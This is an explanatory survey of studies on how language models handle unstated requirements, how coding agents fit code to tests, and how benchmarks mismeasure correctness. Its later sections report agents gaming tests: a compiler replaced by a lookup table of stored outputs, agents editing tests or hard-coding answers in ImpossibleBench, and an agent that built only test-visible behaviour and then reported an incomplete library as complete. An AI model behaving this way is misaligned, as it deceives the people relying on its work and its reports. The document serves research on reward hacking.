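*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models meet unstated requirements. The study looked at the standing instructions, or *prompts*, that developers write for products built on a language model. The three products explained code, gave travel advice and wrote product descriptions. Each had 20 plausible requirements, and each prompt stated only ten of them. The researchers counted an unstated requirement as guessed if at least 98% of the model's answers met it.

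The models met 41.1% of the unstated requirements. They did best on format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning travellers about the weather (22.9%). Such special cases are also easy for a developer to forget.

One model may guess an unstated requirement correctly, and its replacement may miss it. When the researchers compared versions of the same model, the newer version met 5.9% of unstated requirements more than 20% less often, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim. A developer who relies on such a default is like the makers of Flash, who relied on the direction in which `memcpy` happened to copy.

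Stating every requirement can also lead a model to miss some of them. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each was the only one in the prompt, but GPT-4o met 85.0% when a prompt contained 19. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may be out of date. The outputs were also customer-facing text, not programs.

### Hidden requirements in DevIntent

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) ran a similar experiment on code. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a public set of short Python exercises, and removed some requirements from each. For each problem, a *stated test* checked the remaining requirements, and one to three hidden tests checked the removed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five programs per problem.

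For each problem, the *intent violation rate* is

(programs that pass the stated test but fail a hidden test) ÷ (programs that pass the stated test)

If four of the five programs pass the stated test and three of those fail a hidden test, the rate is 3/4. The overall figure is the average of this rate over all problems where at least one program passed the stated test.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
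|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Average violation rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems with a rate of 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Problems with a rate between 0 and 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Problems with a rate of 1 | 25 | 27 |
| Problems with no passing program | 2 | 3 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that either model is better. Its clearest result is that nearly all the per-problem violation rates are 0 or 1. If every program had the same 54.5% chance of a violation, all five programs for a problem would agree only about 7% of the time, or on roughly three of Sonnet's 47 problems. Sonnet's five programs agreed on 45. So a model tended to resolve the same gap in the same way each time, and whether a program violated the hidden requirements depended mostly on the problem. But five programs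 per problem are too few to show that a model always resolves a gap the same way, because one that violated a requirement 90% of the time would still do so in all five programs in 59% of cases.

In one problem, the original request was for the unique elements of a list in sorted order. The models saw only "Return the unique elements in a list." A natural solution keeps the first copy of each number and leaves the order alone:

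```
def solution(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

| Test | Input | Expected output | This program's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | −2, 4, 4, 6, 6 | −2, 4, 6 | −2, 4, 6 |
| Hidden | −2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3 | −2, 0, 3, 5 | −2, 0, 5, 3 |

The program passes the stated test because that test's input is already sorted. Every program from either model that passed the stated test failed the hidden one, so both models have a rate of 1. But the shortened request doesn't specify the order, so the program meets the request and the hidden test is too strict for it.

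Another problem asked for the prime factors of a number and also had ascending order as a hidden requirement. Both models scored 0. The usual method divides by the smallest factors first, so the factors come out in ascending order whether or not the programmer thinks about it. A low rate can therefore reflect a convenient algorithm rather than a good inference about intent.

### What the violation rate mixes together

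Nobody could have guessed some of the removed requirements. One request was to swap the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged. The removed requirement was to reverse the text if it contained no letters, so the hidden test expected "1234" to become "4321". A careful reader of the shortened request would return "1234". Another request was to return a sorted copy of a list. The removed requirement was to sort in ascending order if the first and last numbers had an odd sum, and in descending order otherwise. Both models scored 1 on both problems, and almost any programmer would have scored the same.

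The overall rate counts these cases the same way as missed conventions, so it mixes poor inference with missing information, and Haing and colleagues do not report how much each contributes. They confirmed that a correct solution to the original problem passes every test, but this shows only that a program can meet the requirements, not that a reader could infer them. One person decided what counted as the intent. The setup is also slightly unclear, because Haing and colleagues write that the models were given the stated test, but the prompt they print contains only the request.

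A fairer measure would first ask several readers what the shortened request implies. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, uses the evaluated models as readers. If more than half of them skip a requirement that the request never states, the audit classifies the request as faulty, not the programs. By this rule, the request would be at fault in all 25 problems on which Sonnet scored 1, because GPT-4.1 also scored 1 on each of them.

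A requirement could be clear to people even though most models miss it. As *TestJack* acknowledges, models may share a misreading, or may recognise a requirement and skip it because tests give no credit for it.

### When every program follows the same wrong reading

If a request has two readings, a model asked to write the program many times might follow one reading in some programs and the other in the rest. Several tools for detecting vague requests depend on this. ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs, groups them by behaviour, and asks the user a clarifying question if there is more than one group. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes SpecFix, which uses the differences between groups to rewrite the request.

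Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether vague requests really produce varied programs. For each task, their main procedure worked as follows:

1. Have the model write a program and run it on the benchmark's test inputs.
2. Put it in the same group as an earlier program if their outputs match on every input, or start a new group if they don't.
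3. Stop when a second group appears or after ten programs.

If all ten programs fall into one group, the model has shown *semantic collapse* on that task. The collapse is *detrimental* if the shared behaviour is wrong. In one task, the function had to find the largest value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, but the benchmark's tests required the largest whole number. For a list containing 3, 7.5 and a word, the programs would return 7.5 instead of 3.

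Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three benchmarks, each in its original form and in deliberately defective versions. MBPP and HumanEval contain short functions, while LiveCodeBench contains competition problems. On the original tasks, detrimental collapse affected about 3% or more of HumanEval, 10–16% of MBPP and 18–32% of LiveCodeBench, depending on the model. On the defective versions of MBPP, it affected 23–55%. GPT-4.1-mini's results show the pattern:

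| Benchmark | Version of the request | Tasks with detrimental collapse |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Original | 11.1% |
| MBPP | Ambiguous | 23.0% |
| MBPP | Incomplete | 32.3% |
| MBPP | Contradictory | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | Original | 3.0% |
| HumanEval | Vague | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | Original | 32.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Vague | 31.9% |

The vague requests produced more varied programs on average, as the tools' designers expected. But all ten programs still behaved alike on 50.3% to 73.0% of the defective MBPP tasks.

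These rates include failures that don't come from misreading. LiveCodeBench problems are hard, and making them vague hardly changed the result, so many of the consistent failures there probably come from difficulty. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench requests also include sample inputs and outputs, which partly make up for vague wording. No program can meet a contradictory request, and the researchers counted only the original task's behaviour as correct, so some of the "wrong" programs may be reasonable answers to the request the model received, as in DevIntent.

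The detectors cannot distinguish ten programs that agree on the wrong behaviour from ten that agree on the right one, whether the fault lies with the model or with the request. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini and a second model in the role of the user. The procedure returned a wrong program without asking anything on 11.0% to 49.7% of tasks, depending on the defective set. Its questions improved results on other tasks, but they concerned only differences between programs the model had already written, so they could not raise a reading that none of those programs followed.

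Writing more programs helps only a little. By the same calculation as for random tests, if ten programs behave alike, the 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one behaves differently is still about 26%. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $1.30 for one program per task. Going from 10 programs to 25 reduced GPT-4.1-mini's detrimental collapse on the original MBPP tasks only from 11.1% to 8.5%.

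Jia and colleagues had already found a case of collapse. Their request had the same two readings as Lahiri's "remove duplicates", but it included an example that showed which one was right. All 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote followed the wrong reading and failed the example.

In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote HumanEval requests to make them ambiguous and compared pairs of programs from the same model. The share of GPT-4's pairs with different test results rose from 14.09% to 28.29%, so disagreement between programs is some evidence of ambiguity. But about 72% of the pairs written from ambiguous requests still passed and failed the same tests.

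They also asked models directly whether a request was ambiguous. Only about half of the requests that the models called ambiguous really were. If clear and ambiguous requests were equally common, a model could match that score by calling every request ambiguous. The study's models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, are now old, and newer ones may do better.

### Do people guess better?

No published experiment seems to have given the same vague requests to models and to human programmers and compared their guesses. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) argues, like Lahiri, that people are more likely than models to clear up a vague request by asking questions, but a programmer who doesn't ask might guess no better than a model.

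The closest human evidence comes from research on a different question, whether people who work separately make the same mistakes. This matters for *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about 0.03% of inputs. If all three fail on the same inputs, the system still fails on 1% of inputs, and voting has no benefit.

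In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

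Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two of the tests, eight versions failed.

The shared mistakes were subtle. For instance, the program had to recognise when three points lie on a straight line, which means the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the shared mistakes came from ambiguity in the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment. So people make some of the same mistakes even when the request is clear, but the experiment doesn't show how they fill in a vague one.

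Supporters of N-version programming disputed Knight and Leveson's experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two wrote that some critics had made inaccurate statements about it. They concluded that voting among versions may still help, but less than predicted by a calculation that assumes the versions fail independently.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

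Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 attempts, of which 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In a million further tests, at least two versions failed on the same test 429 times, whereas about 115 such cases would be expected if the versions failed independently.

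The ratio of observed to expected failures was lower for the agents than for the students, but this doesn't show that agents are more independent than people, because the ratio depends heavily on which versions are included. Among the 13 agent versions written in Pascal, the students' language, it was 155.

Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. For the points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 2), the circle through all three has a radius of 5, while a circle of radius 4 centred on (4, 0) also contains them. If the given radius is 4.5, the points fit, but the faulty versions reject them.

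Ron and colleagues traced a smaller group of failures to the specification. It doesn't settle which of two mathematically equivalent ways of comparing angles to use, and with rounded numbers the two can give different answers.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million tests, from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three. The worst single version failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one version in a group made, but not those that two shared. Of the 158 pairs from different tools in which both versions failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, so using different tools didn't guarantee different mistakes.

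Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found similar limits on a wider range of tasks. They had twelve models solve 224 contest problems, each with a precise statement and a single correct behaviour. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Telling the models to be unconventional made almost no difference.

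In these two experiments, the specification ruled out most of the shared failures, so they were errors. When a request is vague, agents can also make the same choice because they share a default. Suppose ten agents write the function that sorts people by age, and all ten use Python's built-in sort. Every version will keep people of equal age in sign-up order. The agents would do the same if the organiser wanted alphabetical order but hadn't mentioned it, so their agreement is not evidence of what the organiser wants. An agent that reviews the code may share the default and raise no objection.

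## What changes when an agent can run the tests until they pass?

Coding agents usually work in a loop, running the tests and changing the program until every test passes. The finished program belongs to A(T), the set of programs that pass the tests, but no step in the loop favours programs that also meet the specification. If the program is correct, it is because the agent tends to write correct programs or the tests reject the incorrect ones it writes.

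Repetition changes what a pass is worth, even if the agent learns nothing from its failures. Suppose each attempt is right with probability g, and a wrong program passes the tests with probability q. If the attempts are independent and the agent stops at the first pass, the accepted program is right with probability

g / (g + (1 − g)q)

Now give the agent 100 easy tasks, with g = 50%, and 100 hard ones, with g = 1%. Let q be 5% for both. On average:

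| | Right | Wrong but passing | Failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task | 51 | 7 | 142 |
| Repeat until the tests pass | 112 | 88 | 0 |

Letting the agent retry until the tests pass more than doubles the number of correct programs. But on the hard tasks, the tests would have caught nearly all the failures after a single attempt, and retrying turns most of those failures into wrong programs that pass. With the same tests and agent, the share of passing programs that are wrong rises from 13% to 44%.

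Real agents read the failure and edit the program to remove it, rather than making independent attempts. This makes a correct program more likely, because a failing test often points to a real mistake. It can also make an incorrect program more likely to pass, because the easiest edit may correct the output only for the tested input. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

### The same loop in program repair

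Researchers met this problem long before coding agents existed. *Automatically finding patches using genetic programming* (2009), by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, introduced GenProg, which repairs faulty programs automatically. The user supplies the program and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of the bug. GenProg builds candidate patches by inserting, deleting and moving existing code, as squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair* explains. The number of tests each candidate passes guides the search, which ends when one passes them all.

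*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes the test suite as encoding "both the defect and required functionality". On this view, behaviour that no test covers isn't required.

GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found a correct one for only 2 of the 105. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch gave the right output even on the test suite's own inputs. Some tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so a program that printed nothing could pass.

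Another 110 patches did give the right outputs on those inputs, but 104 of them amounted to a single deletion. Suppose a sign-up program crashes when it tries to save a missing emergency contact. Deleting the line that saves contacts stops the crash, and if no test checks that contacts are saved, the patch passes. The real patches removed features that users wanted, and some introduced security holes.

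Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see how much GenProg's search contributed. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, 3 of which it fixed correctly, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

The researchers also reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly, after repairing the tests and adding cases that exposed the wrong patches. This time it produced no patches, because the stronger tests rejected the wrong ones and GenProg still couldn't find a correct fix. Of the 105 "bugs", 36 were changes the developers had made to the program's behaviour on purpose, so there was nothing to repair.

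A later tool, Prophet, found correct patches for 14 of the 105 by learning from patches that people had written, so progress came partly from better candidate patches. A language model draws on much more information about ordinary code in each attempt than GenProg did, which is a good reason to expect fewer absurd patches from it. The 2009 paper, whose accompanying talk was titled "It does what you say, not what you mean", won an award in 2019 as the most influential paper from its conference.

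### Visible and held-out tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far passing the visible tests overstates what an agent has built. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel, with reference implementations of 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

For each task, the agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a visible test suite that covers the features one at a time. The held-out tests combine the same features. In the database task, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query. The gap is

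Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 percentage points. Each reference implementation passes both suites, so a program can pass every test in both and have no gap.

Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and held-out scores, depending on the strategy for choosing which version of the program to develop further.

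Larger tasks had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a trend to the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, and found that this gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference implementation. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

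They attribute the growth to interactions between features, which multiply much faster than the features do. But the larger tasks also had fewer tests per line of code. Tasks under 10,000 lines averaged 53 visible tests and tasks over 25,000 lines averaged 54, although the larger tasks' reference implementations were about nine times as long. The trend therefore doesn't show what would happen if a team wrote more tests as its program grew.

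Stronger models had smaller gaps, though no model's gap reached zero. All the models had similar visible scores, so a team that switched to a weaker model might see no warning in its test report. In an experiment described in a later section, a strong builder with precise specifications showed no gap, so the gap is not inevitable.

In one run, an agent had to build a C compiler, and an outer search program chose which of the agent's versions to keep. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. For a later version, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. This version just looked up each input and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program kept it because its visible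 score was higher.

More searching didn't reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and in several settings the largest gaps grew. An earlier study by the same team, printed as an appendix, found a similar trend in code for graphics processors. The visible score measured how fast one piece of code ran alone, and the held-out score measured how fast a whole training job ran with it. After 10 steps, the share of tasks that improved on the visible score was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the held-out score. After 100 steps, the difference was 57.8 points. Some of that difference may come from legitimate speedups, because making one piece of code faster doesn't help much if the job spends most of its time elsewhere.

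### What the gap measures

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was supposed to track. But an agent can pass the visible tests and fail the held-out ones in at least three ways:

- *Omission:* the agent leaves out something the specification requires, or gets it wrong, and no visible test exposes this.
- *Building only what is tested:* the agent uses the tests to decide what to build, and neglects requirements that they don't reach.
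- *Cheating:* the agent makes the tests pass by a route that could not count as doing the task, such as storing the expected answers or altering the tests.

Ordinary bugs can produce a large gap between visible and held-out test results even when the agent hasn't gamed the tests. Suppose a program passes every visible test, but each feature works on only 90% of new uses. If the errors are independent, a held-out test that combines five features passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is a gap of 41 points.

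SpecBench's results suggest that much of the gap is of this kind. The researchers classified the finished programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Far more often, each feature worked alone but shared no information with the others. In the database task, the code for grouping rows didn't account for columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues write that this fault isn't deliberate reward hacking.

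Zhao and colleagues also gave agents visible tests that combined features. If the agents had only lacked a reason to make the features work together, these tests should have helped on every task. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points. The gap grew by 25 points in the compiler task and barely changed in several others. They conclude that some combinations are hard to build.

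Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a second C compiler under continuous human supervision, using a different test suite, so nobody had fitted it to SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler still had a gap of 14.5 points. It handled over 97% of the held-out combinations in valid programs, but it also accepted many invalid ones, such as a program that declares the same variable twice. Its developers' test suite contained only valid programs. Calling this omission reward hacking hides the remedy, which is to test invalid programs too.

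A small gap can also mislead. Some of the compilers in the study had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both suites, so the held-out score matters more than the gap.

Held-out tests may not be the best way to catch cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. A language model that judged the agents' solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

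### A perfect score for a library that nobody uses

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) found a clear case of building only what is tested. They had GitHub's coding agent, Copilot CLI, rebuild a data table for web pages from Microsoft's Fluent UI, and tried it with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The original uses the React framework, and the agents had to deliver a reusable library for another framework, Angular. The original served as the reference implementation, so its behaviour was correct by definition.

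A library has no page of its own. The 222 tests therefore ran in a browser on a demo page, which was supposed to get its behaviour from the library. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Each model did three runs under each of three conditions, which makes 18 runs:

| Condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs with a dead or absent library part |
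|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 148 to 189 | 0 of 6 |
| Access, with a warning not to treat the tests as the goal | 222 in four runs, 221 and 161 in the others | 2 of 6 |
| Access, with looser instructions | 221 or 222 | 5 of 6 |

The run that scored 161 had access but never ran the suite. The other 11 runs with access all scored 221 or 222.

Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo used the library for row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. They called one of these parts *absent* if the library had no working version of it, and *dead* if the library had one but the demo used its own copy. At least one part was dead or absent in 7 of the 12 runs with access. One of these runs had no library, only a single file of 1,758 lines, and still passed 221 tests.

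To confirm that a part was dead, the researchers replaced its code with code that did nothing and reran the tests. In one run with a dead resizing part, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run whose demo used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail. None of the twelve parts that the researchers had classified as dead affected the tests.

The instructions in all 18 runs required reusable building blocks and ruled out "monolithic demos", but no test checked for this. The tests didn't force the agents to break the requirement, since four of the Claude runs scored 222 with a library that the demo actually used. Ma and colleagues don't regard the other runs as cheating, because the tests were correct and the agents satisfied them honestly.

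The agents' notes show that the tests influenced what they built. In one run, GPT-5.5 set out to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". It then reported that the library was complete, although three of the four parts were missing. Access to the tests also seems to have led agents to neglect other good practices. In each of its three runs without access, Claude included 10 or 11 files of its own tests and the file needed to publish the library as a package. It included neither in any of its six runs with access.

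The experiment covered one task, with two models and six runs per condition, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. The looser instructions differed from the stricter ones in several ways, and it is unclear which one mattered. The comparison with the first condition is also uneven, because agents without the tests built no demo. The researchers wrote a demo for each of those libraries and made it use the library, so a dead part was impossible in those six runs. An absent part was still possible, but there were none.

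### When the agent relies on its own tests

Many agents are given no test suite and stop when tests they chose themselves pass. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such a pass indicates correct code. They took 73 features from the histories of real software projects and divided each into 2 to 10 stages, such as adding a function that starts a job, then adding one that also waits for the result. Ten agents built the features stage by stage on top of their own earlier code. The researchers checked every stage with hidden tests and never showed the agents the results.

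About 74% of stages ended with the agent's own last tests passing. The table gives the share of stages that then passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour:

| Stages | All stages | Stages where the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole study | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a stage that passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a stage that failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In each row, knowing that the agent's own tests passed raises the estimate by only one or two points. Knowing whether the previous stage was right changes the estimate much more, but the agent doesn't have that information. After a failed stage, agents missed the earlier error about 95% of the time.

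Part of the explanation is that an agent keeps working until its tests pass, so most stages end with passing tests whether or not the program is right. Failing tests weren't very informative either, since 45.2% of stages where the agent's last tests failed still passed the hidden tests. The agents usually dismissed such failures as unrelated to their changes or as older than them. This may often have been true, but they confirmed it on the original code in only 7% of those cases.

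More thorough tests helped only somewhat. Stages passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time when their tests covered every requirement, and 42.1% of the time when their tests covered only some. A test can cover the right requirement and still check for the wrong answer, a problem Sion and April warned about with agents that write both code and tests.

Wang and colleagues checked whether their hidden tests required something the agents couldn't have known. They sampled 60 stages where the agent's tests had addressed every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests had failed. The first unmet expectation was explicit in a specification in 34 cases, implied by a specification in 12, and implied by the existing code in 14. Only one researcher made these judgements, but they suggest that in most of the failures the agent's code broke a requirement that had already been decided.

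The errors add up from stage to stage. Across all agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of features worked at the end. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, passed 83.6% of first stages and completed 49.3% of features. These failures are omissions and mistakes, since the agents had no hidden test results to fit their code to.

### Changing the tests instead of the program

Cheating is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because a program can pass the tests without cheating. To rule this out, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, for example by requiring a prime-number function to reject 7. They instructed the agent to follow the task description and leave the tests alone. Any program that passed therefore violated the specification.

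GPT-5 passed 76% of a set of tasks based on bugs in real projects, each with one altered test. An agent might take a single odd test as a correction to a vague description, so a stricter version kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. No program can pass both without cheating, yet GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks. On short, self-contained problems with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%.

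Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted calls so it could return different outputs for the same input. A few returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

The conditions under which an agent works made a large difference:

- **Repeated attempts.** With several attempts and feedback, the average pass rate on the original tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%.
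- **Wording.** On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests.
- **A way out.** When agents could hand a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's rate on the real-project tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.
- **Hidden tests.** Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved more of that performance and prevented editing, though not the other tricks.

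These models date from 2025, and some newer ones cheat far less. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the rates at which current models cheated across 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these figures:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
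| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios differ from ImpossibleBench's, so comparing the two sets of rates doesn't measure progress. The rates do show that giving an agent a score to reach doesn't inevitably lead to heavy cheating. According to a Gray Swan report quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, models often learn to cheat in training, when they get a reward for passing a check.

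Gray Swan also argues that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. If an agent had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, it would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

A low cheating rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to harder ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder variants, where an honest solution was more difficult to find. Simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit cut cheating by 88% without lowering the share of tasks completed.

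## How much wrong behaviour gets past tests in real projects?

To find out how often code that passes its tests is wrong, researchers need a second judgement that doesn't rely on the same tests. In real projects, they have relied on reviews by the code's maintainers, the researchers' own close reading, separate security tests and user reports. These judgements cover different things, so the results don't combine into a single error rate.

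### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a review of solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The reviewers were *maintainers*, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. In the benchmark, an agent receives a project's code and a description of the problem, and an automated grader runs tests on its solution.

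Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had been accepted before. METR corrects for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, for example, the corrected rate is 34/68, or 50%. The correction is right if maintainers reject 32% of acceptable changes, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one.

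Before the correction, maintainers rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, depending on the model. After it, they would still reject roughly half. Across all tasks, the corrected acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate. The gap in the three projects ranged from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

A rejected change doesn't necessarily behave wrongly. The maintainers could give three main reasons:

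- **Core functionality:** the change doesn't solve the problem, or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the change solves the problem but damages something else.
- **Code quality:** the change is wordy, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, basic functional errors accounted for "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. The headline figure of one half also counts rejections for code quality, so it overstates the share of wrong programs unless the maintainers who reviewed the code also missed many bugs.

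The mix of these reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing changes had faulty core functionality. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks that had previously failed the tests now passed, with poor code quality as the only remaining problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality.

An earlier and much smaller review, METR's *Research Update*, gives a number for each reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the maintainers' hidden tests 38% of the time. METR staff then examined 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, most had poor documentation or formatting, and one had faulty core functionality. One change in four with faulty core functionality is compatible with a true rate anywhere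 from about 1% to 81%.

METR doesn't conclude from the larger review that agents can't satisfy maintainers. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers worked without the automated checks they normally use. They may also have recognised some human changes, since these were already part of the project, which would raise the 68% baseline and make the models look worse. The newest model in the review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better.

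### Benchmarks whose tests err in both directions

The tests in SWE-bench Verified seldom rejected good work in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one of the tasks. A newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, has far more over-strict tests. OpenAI had recommended it after finding serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing SWE-Bench Pro.

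OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher then made the final judgements, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

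The audit found four main kinds of fault. The examples here apply them to the function that sorts people by age:

| Fault | Example | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Over-strict test | The test requires a helper function with a particular name, which the request never mentions | Rejects a valid program |
| Underspecified request | The test requires alphabetical order for people of equal age, and nothing in the request or the code suggests it | Rejects a valid program |
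| Misleading request | The request asks for the youngest first, but the test expects the oldest first | Rejects a program that follows the request |
| Low-coverage test | No test contains two people of the same age | Accepts program A, which loses people |

The agents judged low-coverage tests to be the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers in 9.4% (about 69 tasks). Roughly a quarter of the benchmark has other faults that can reject valid programs.

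If those tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 77%. The best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have passed some tests that required something the request didn't specify. They may have guessed the project's usual choice or reproduced its real code from their training data. A high score on such a benchmark can therefore include both wrong programs that passed and lucky guesses about what the tests required.

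The audit probably undercounts low-coverage tests. Its filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, but low-coverage tests let wrong programs pass. Engineers closely reviewed only the flagged tasks, so they would not have seen a low-coverage test that the filter missed. The percentages also count tasks rather than submitted programs, and a low-coverage test does harm only when it accepts a wrong program from an agent.

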